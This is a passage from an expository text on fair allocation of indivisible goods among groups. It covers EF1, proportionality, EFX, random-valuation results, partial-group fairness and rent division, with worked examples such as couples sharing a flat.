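| 3 and 3 | 3 | each wants a different pair | each wants a different pair |

In the first example, the single person needs at least two goods. The other group then has at most two, and one of its members wants exactly the two goods the group lacks.

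With four goods, five people are not enough for a counterexample. There are six ways to give each group two goods, and each person can reject at most one of them, so at least one division is rejected by nobody. Suppose a member of the first group rejects both {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Rejecting {1, 2} means that she values it less than good 3 alone, which is what remains of the other bundle without good 4. Similarly, she values {1, 3} less than good 2 alone. But {1, 3} is worth at least as much as good 3, and {1, 2} at least as much as good 2, so each bundle would be worth less than the other. She can't reject both {1, 2} and {3, 4} either, because she values one of them at least as much as the other.

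This argument holds for any monotone values. With more goods, the problem becomes how many colours a certain graph needs, and Kyropoulou and colleagues showed that the guarantee for five people would extend to any number of goods if a conjecture by Amir Jafari and Sharareh Alipour is true. They proved their positive results for yes/no valuations directly. If exactly the same people want two goods, giving one to each group doesn't affect anyone's comparison, so only finitely many cases remain to check.

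Deciding whether an EF1 allocation exists for two groups of arbitrary size is NP-complete, even with yes/no valuations. The proof turns logical formulas into allocation problems. Each variable becomes a good, and giving the good to the first group makes the variable true. Each condition "at least one of these three variables is true" becomes a member of the first group who wants those three goods, and each condition "at least one of these three is false" becomes a member of the second group who wants those three goods. A member who wants three goods needs at least one of them for EF1, so an EF1 allocation exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

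### Proportionality for small groups

Gölz and Yaghoubizade proved that if no group has more than s members, there is always an allocation of whole goods that is PROPs and Pareto efficient. More strongly, for any ordering of the members within each group, there is such an allocation that is PROP1 for the first member, PROP2 for the second, and so on. Four couples dividing the weeks at a cottage can therefore always find an efficient allocation that is PROP1 for one spouse in each couple and PROP2 for the other.

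Their algorithm starts from a fractional allocation that maximises the total of everyone's values, subject to every member getting at least 1/k. It fixes every entry that is already 0 or 1 and solves the programme again for the rest. If every remaining entry lies strictly between 0 and 1, the number of entries is at most the number of split goods plus the number of members whose conditions are still in force. Each split good has at least two recipients, so there are at most as many split goods as such members. Hence, for at least one group, the fractions it holds add up to no more than the number of its members whose conditions are still in force.

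The algorithm then drops the last of these members from the programme. If she is the second member, her group's fractions add up to at most two goods, and the group's whole goods and fractions together are worth at least 1/k to her. Her two favourite goods outside the group's whole goods are worth at least as much to her as those fractions, so she has PROP2 even if her group gets nothing more.

The final allocation is also efficient, even compared with allocations that split goods. A fractional allocation is efficient exactly when it maximises a positively weighted sum of all members' values, which means that each good goes only to groups with the highest weighted total for it. The algorithm gives each good only to a group that had a share of it at the start, so the final allocation maximises the same sum.

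Discrepancy theory gives stronger bounds for large groups, of order √n₁ or better, but for couples PROP2 is the best guarantee known to Gölz and Yaghoubizade. They conjecture that a PROP1 allocation always exists for couples. They have proved this in two cases, when there are at most two goods per couple and when all spouses have yes/no valuations and want the same number of goods.

A PROP1 division may not exist when groups have three members. Suppose five groups of three divide nine goods, which are split into three sets of three. In each group, each member dislikes a different set and wants the other six goods equally. A fifth of six is more than one, so PROP1 requires every person's group to get at least one good that person wants. But with nine goods and five groups, some group gets at most one good, so at least one of its members gets nothing they want.

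Such failures seem to be rare in practice. Gölz and Yaghoubizade took 254 problems with at least four people from the website Spliddit and paired the people into couples in many ways. An EF1 allocation existed for all of the more than 13,000 pairings, and an exactly envy-free one for 44% of pairings on average. The algorithm gave everyone PROP1 in 99% of cases, and a variant that drops only one member at a time did so in all of them. The couples were artificial, since Spliddit's users had valued the goods as individuals, and half of the problems had at most six goods.

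### Ignoring any good

EF1 lets an envious agent ignore the most valuable good in the other bundle. A stricter criterion, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), requires her envy to end whichever good she ignores, even the least valuable. EFX can be impossible even when a couple shares one bundle and a single person gets the other. Suppose the husband wants goods 1 to 3, the wife wants goods 4 to 6, and the single person wants all six. The single person needs at least three goods, so one spouse gets at most one good that they want. If that spouse gets none, they still envy the single person after ignoring any one good. If they get one, the other bundle contains two goods they want and at least one they don't, and ignoring an unwanted good leaves their envy in place.

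*EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) shows that an EFX allocation doesn't always exist for single agents with monotone values, using a counterexample with three agents and eight goods (also covered in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World*, December 2026). The counterexample works even for submodular values, under which a good adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. It doesn't settle the additive case, where EFX allocations exist for three agents and, according to *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026), the question is open for four or more.

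### Random values

The counterexamples so far depend on carefully arranged tastes. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2017), in *Asymptotic Existence of Fair Divisions for Groups*, studied random tastes, in a model where k groups have n' members each, for a total of n = kn' people. Each person's value for a good is drawn independently from that good's probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. The distributions may differ between goods, but none may give a single value positive probability, and their variances must all exceed some fixed positive number.

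They proved that an exactly envy-free allocation exists with high probability if the groups are large enough and

m > C·n·log n,

where C is a constant that depends on the smallest variance. A simple greedy rule finds it by giving each good to the group whose members' values for it have the highest total. This rule maximises the total value to all people, so the allocation is also Pareto efficient.

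The rule works because members of the group that wins a good tend to value it slightly more than other people do. The total value of a good to a group of n' people varies by about √n', so the winning group's total exceeds the average by an amount of that order, or about 1/√n' per member. Each group wins about m/k goods, so a member values her own group's bundle more than another's by about (m/k)/√n' on average. Random variation in these values is only of order √(m/k), which is smaller than this advantage by a factor of about √(m/n). When m is a large enough multiple of n·log n, it is therefore unlikely that any of the n people envies another group.

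If two groups differ in size, each good should instead go to the group whose members value it more on average. The proof for this case also assumes that the distribution of values for each good is symmetric around 1/2.

With fewer goods than people, an envy-free allocation exists with probability at most 1/k^(n − m). To see why, fix an allocation and let p_j be the probability that a random person likes bundle j best. These probabilities add up to 1, and all n people are free of envy with probability (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_k)^n'. This is largest when every p_j is 1/k, so it is at most 1/k^n. There are k^m allocations, so the probability that at least one is envy-free is at most k^m · 1/k^n = 1/k^(n − m). For two groups of 50 people and 90 goods, the bound is 1/1,024. Having fewer goods than people rules out envy-freeness for single agents, but groups can sometimes be envy-free with as few as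 one good per group.

The gap between the two results is a factor of order log n. Both assume independent values, but members of a family or citizens of a country often have similar tastes. The model also excludes goods that dominate all others, such as a family house.

The greedy rule gives people a reason to exaggerate, since a group wins more goods if its members report higher values. Giving each good to a random group removes this incentive, because the reports have no effect. Manurangsi and Suksompong proved that if m exceeds a constant times k·log n, every person is likely to value their own group's bundle at no less than a fixed fraction, such as 90%, of any other group's bundle. The constant increases as the fraction approaches 1. The number of goods required grows with the number of groups, but only logarithmically with the number of people.

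### Satisfying part of each group

*Democratic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* proves that two groups of any size, with any monotone values, have an allocation of whole goods that is EF1 for at least half of each group. The median method for connected shares can be adapted to show this. When the goods are in a row, each person has a cut that leaves two parts, both acceptable to them under EF1. Counting from the left, this cut is either just before or just after the first good that makes the goods so far worth at least as much as the rest. Either part remains acceptable to that person if it gets longer, so a cut between the two groups' medians satisfies at least half of each group.

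No larger fraction is possible in general, even with yes/no valuations. Suppose there are very many goods and, for every set of r goods, each group has a member who wants exactly those goods. One of the groups gets at most half of the goods. For a random member of that group, the number of wanted goods the group gets is distributed at best like the number of heads in r fair coin tosses. For even r, EF1 requires this number to be at least r/2. That holds for at most about 75% of the members when r = 2, 69% when r = 4 and 62% when r = 10, and the bound falls towards one half as r grows. Ignoring c goods instead of one lowers the required number by a constant, which makes no difference in the limit.

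For k groups, the paper guarantees at least 1/k of each group EF1 with yes/no valuations and EF2 with any monotone valuations, though its method may take exponential time. The same counterexample shows that 1/k is the best possible fraction for EFc with any fixed c. When members want many goods, almost every member has one bundle that is better than the others by more than c goods. In the group with the fewest goods, at most about 1/k of members like their own group's bundle best.

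A weaker guarantee can hold for more people. Suppose each person only wants their group to get at least one of their c favourite goods. The two groups take turns picking a good. Before each pick, every member whose group has none of their favourites yet votes for each of their favourites still available, with weight 1/2^r if r are left. The group picks the good with the largest total weight, and the members who voted for it are satisfied and stop voting. When the other group takes a good, the remaining voters who wanted it have one fewer favourite left, so their weights double.

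The total weight of the unsatisfied members does not rise over these two picks, because the increase equals the weight that the other group's good had among them, which was at most the weight of the good their own group picked. An unsatisfied member with no favourites left has weight 1, so the final total is the number of disappointed members. The group that picks first starts with a total of at most 1/2^c per member. The group that picks second may lose a good before its first turn, so its total may double. Therefore at least 1 − 1/2^(c−1) of each group's members get one of their c favourites, which is three quarters if c is 3.

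The paper improves the guaranteed fraction to 1 − 2/(2^c + 1) and shows that no method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/2^c. For c = 3, these fractions are 7/9 and 7/8. For any number k of groups whose members have additive values, a similar voting method gives at least a third of each group a bundle worth at least as much to them as their k-th favourite good.

### Rooms and rent

Money can remove envy that whole goods alone would cause, because the groups can divide it as finely as they like. In *Rent Division Among Groups* (2018), Mohammad Ghodsi, Mohamad Latifian and colleagues studied a setting where each group of tenants gets one room and the rents add up to a fixed total. They proved that an allocation free of envy for every tenant always exists if roommates may split their room's rent freely. One may not exist if they have to pay equal shares, or shares proportional to how much each values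 the room.

Suppose two couples rent a flat with a garden room and an attic room for 1,200 a month. In each couple, one spouse values the garden room at 900 and the attic at 300, and the other has the reverse values.

- **Equal shares.** In the couple that gets the garden room, the spouse who prefers the attic gives up 600 of value. They are content only if their half of the garden room's rent is at least 600 lower, so the attic must cost at least 1,200 more than the garden room. By the same reasoning, the couple in the attic is content only if the garden room costs at least 1,200 more than the attic.
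- **Proportional shares.** Each couple's combined value for either room is 1,200. If the garden room's rent is r, each spouse there keeps a fraction a = 1 − r/1,200 of their value for it. Let b be the corresponding fraction for the attic. The attic lover in the garden room needs 300a ≥ 900b, and the garden lover in the attic needs 300b ≥ 900a. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 0, but a + b = 1 because the rents add up to 1,200.
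- **Free splitting.** Each room costs 600, and whichever spouse prefers the room pays all of it. Everyone then has a benefit of 300 after rent, and would have the same in the other room under the same rule.

The same rule works in general. It treats each group as one tenant whose value for a room is the sum of its members' values. When single tenants value rooms in money, there are always rents at which each likes their own room best, as long as rents may be negative. Each group then splits its rent so that all its members have the same benefit after paying, and would do the same in any other room. Each member's benefit from a room is therefore an equal share of the group's total, so all members rank the rooms as the group does.

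This approach adds up different people's values, as average fairness does, but here the members who like a room more actually compensate the others. Some members may have to be paid to live in a room they dislike. The split also depends on honest reports, since a tenant who hides how much they like a room pays less.

If the tenants can choose their roommates after stating their values, splitting each room's rent equally is enough to avoid envy. One can treat each place in a room as a separate room for one person and find rents at which nobody prefers another place. Places in the same room must then cost the same, or someone would prefer the cheaper one. In the flat, the two garden lovers would share the garden room and the two attic lovers the attic, each paying 300 and keeping a benefit of 600, though the couples might not want this.
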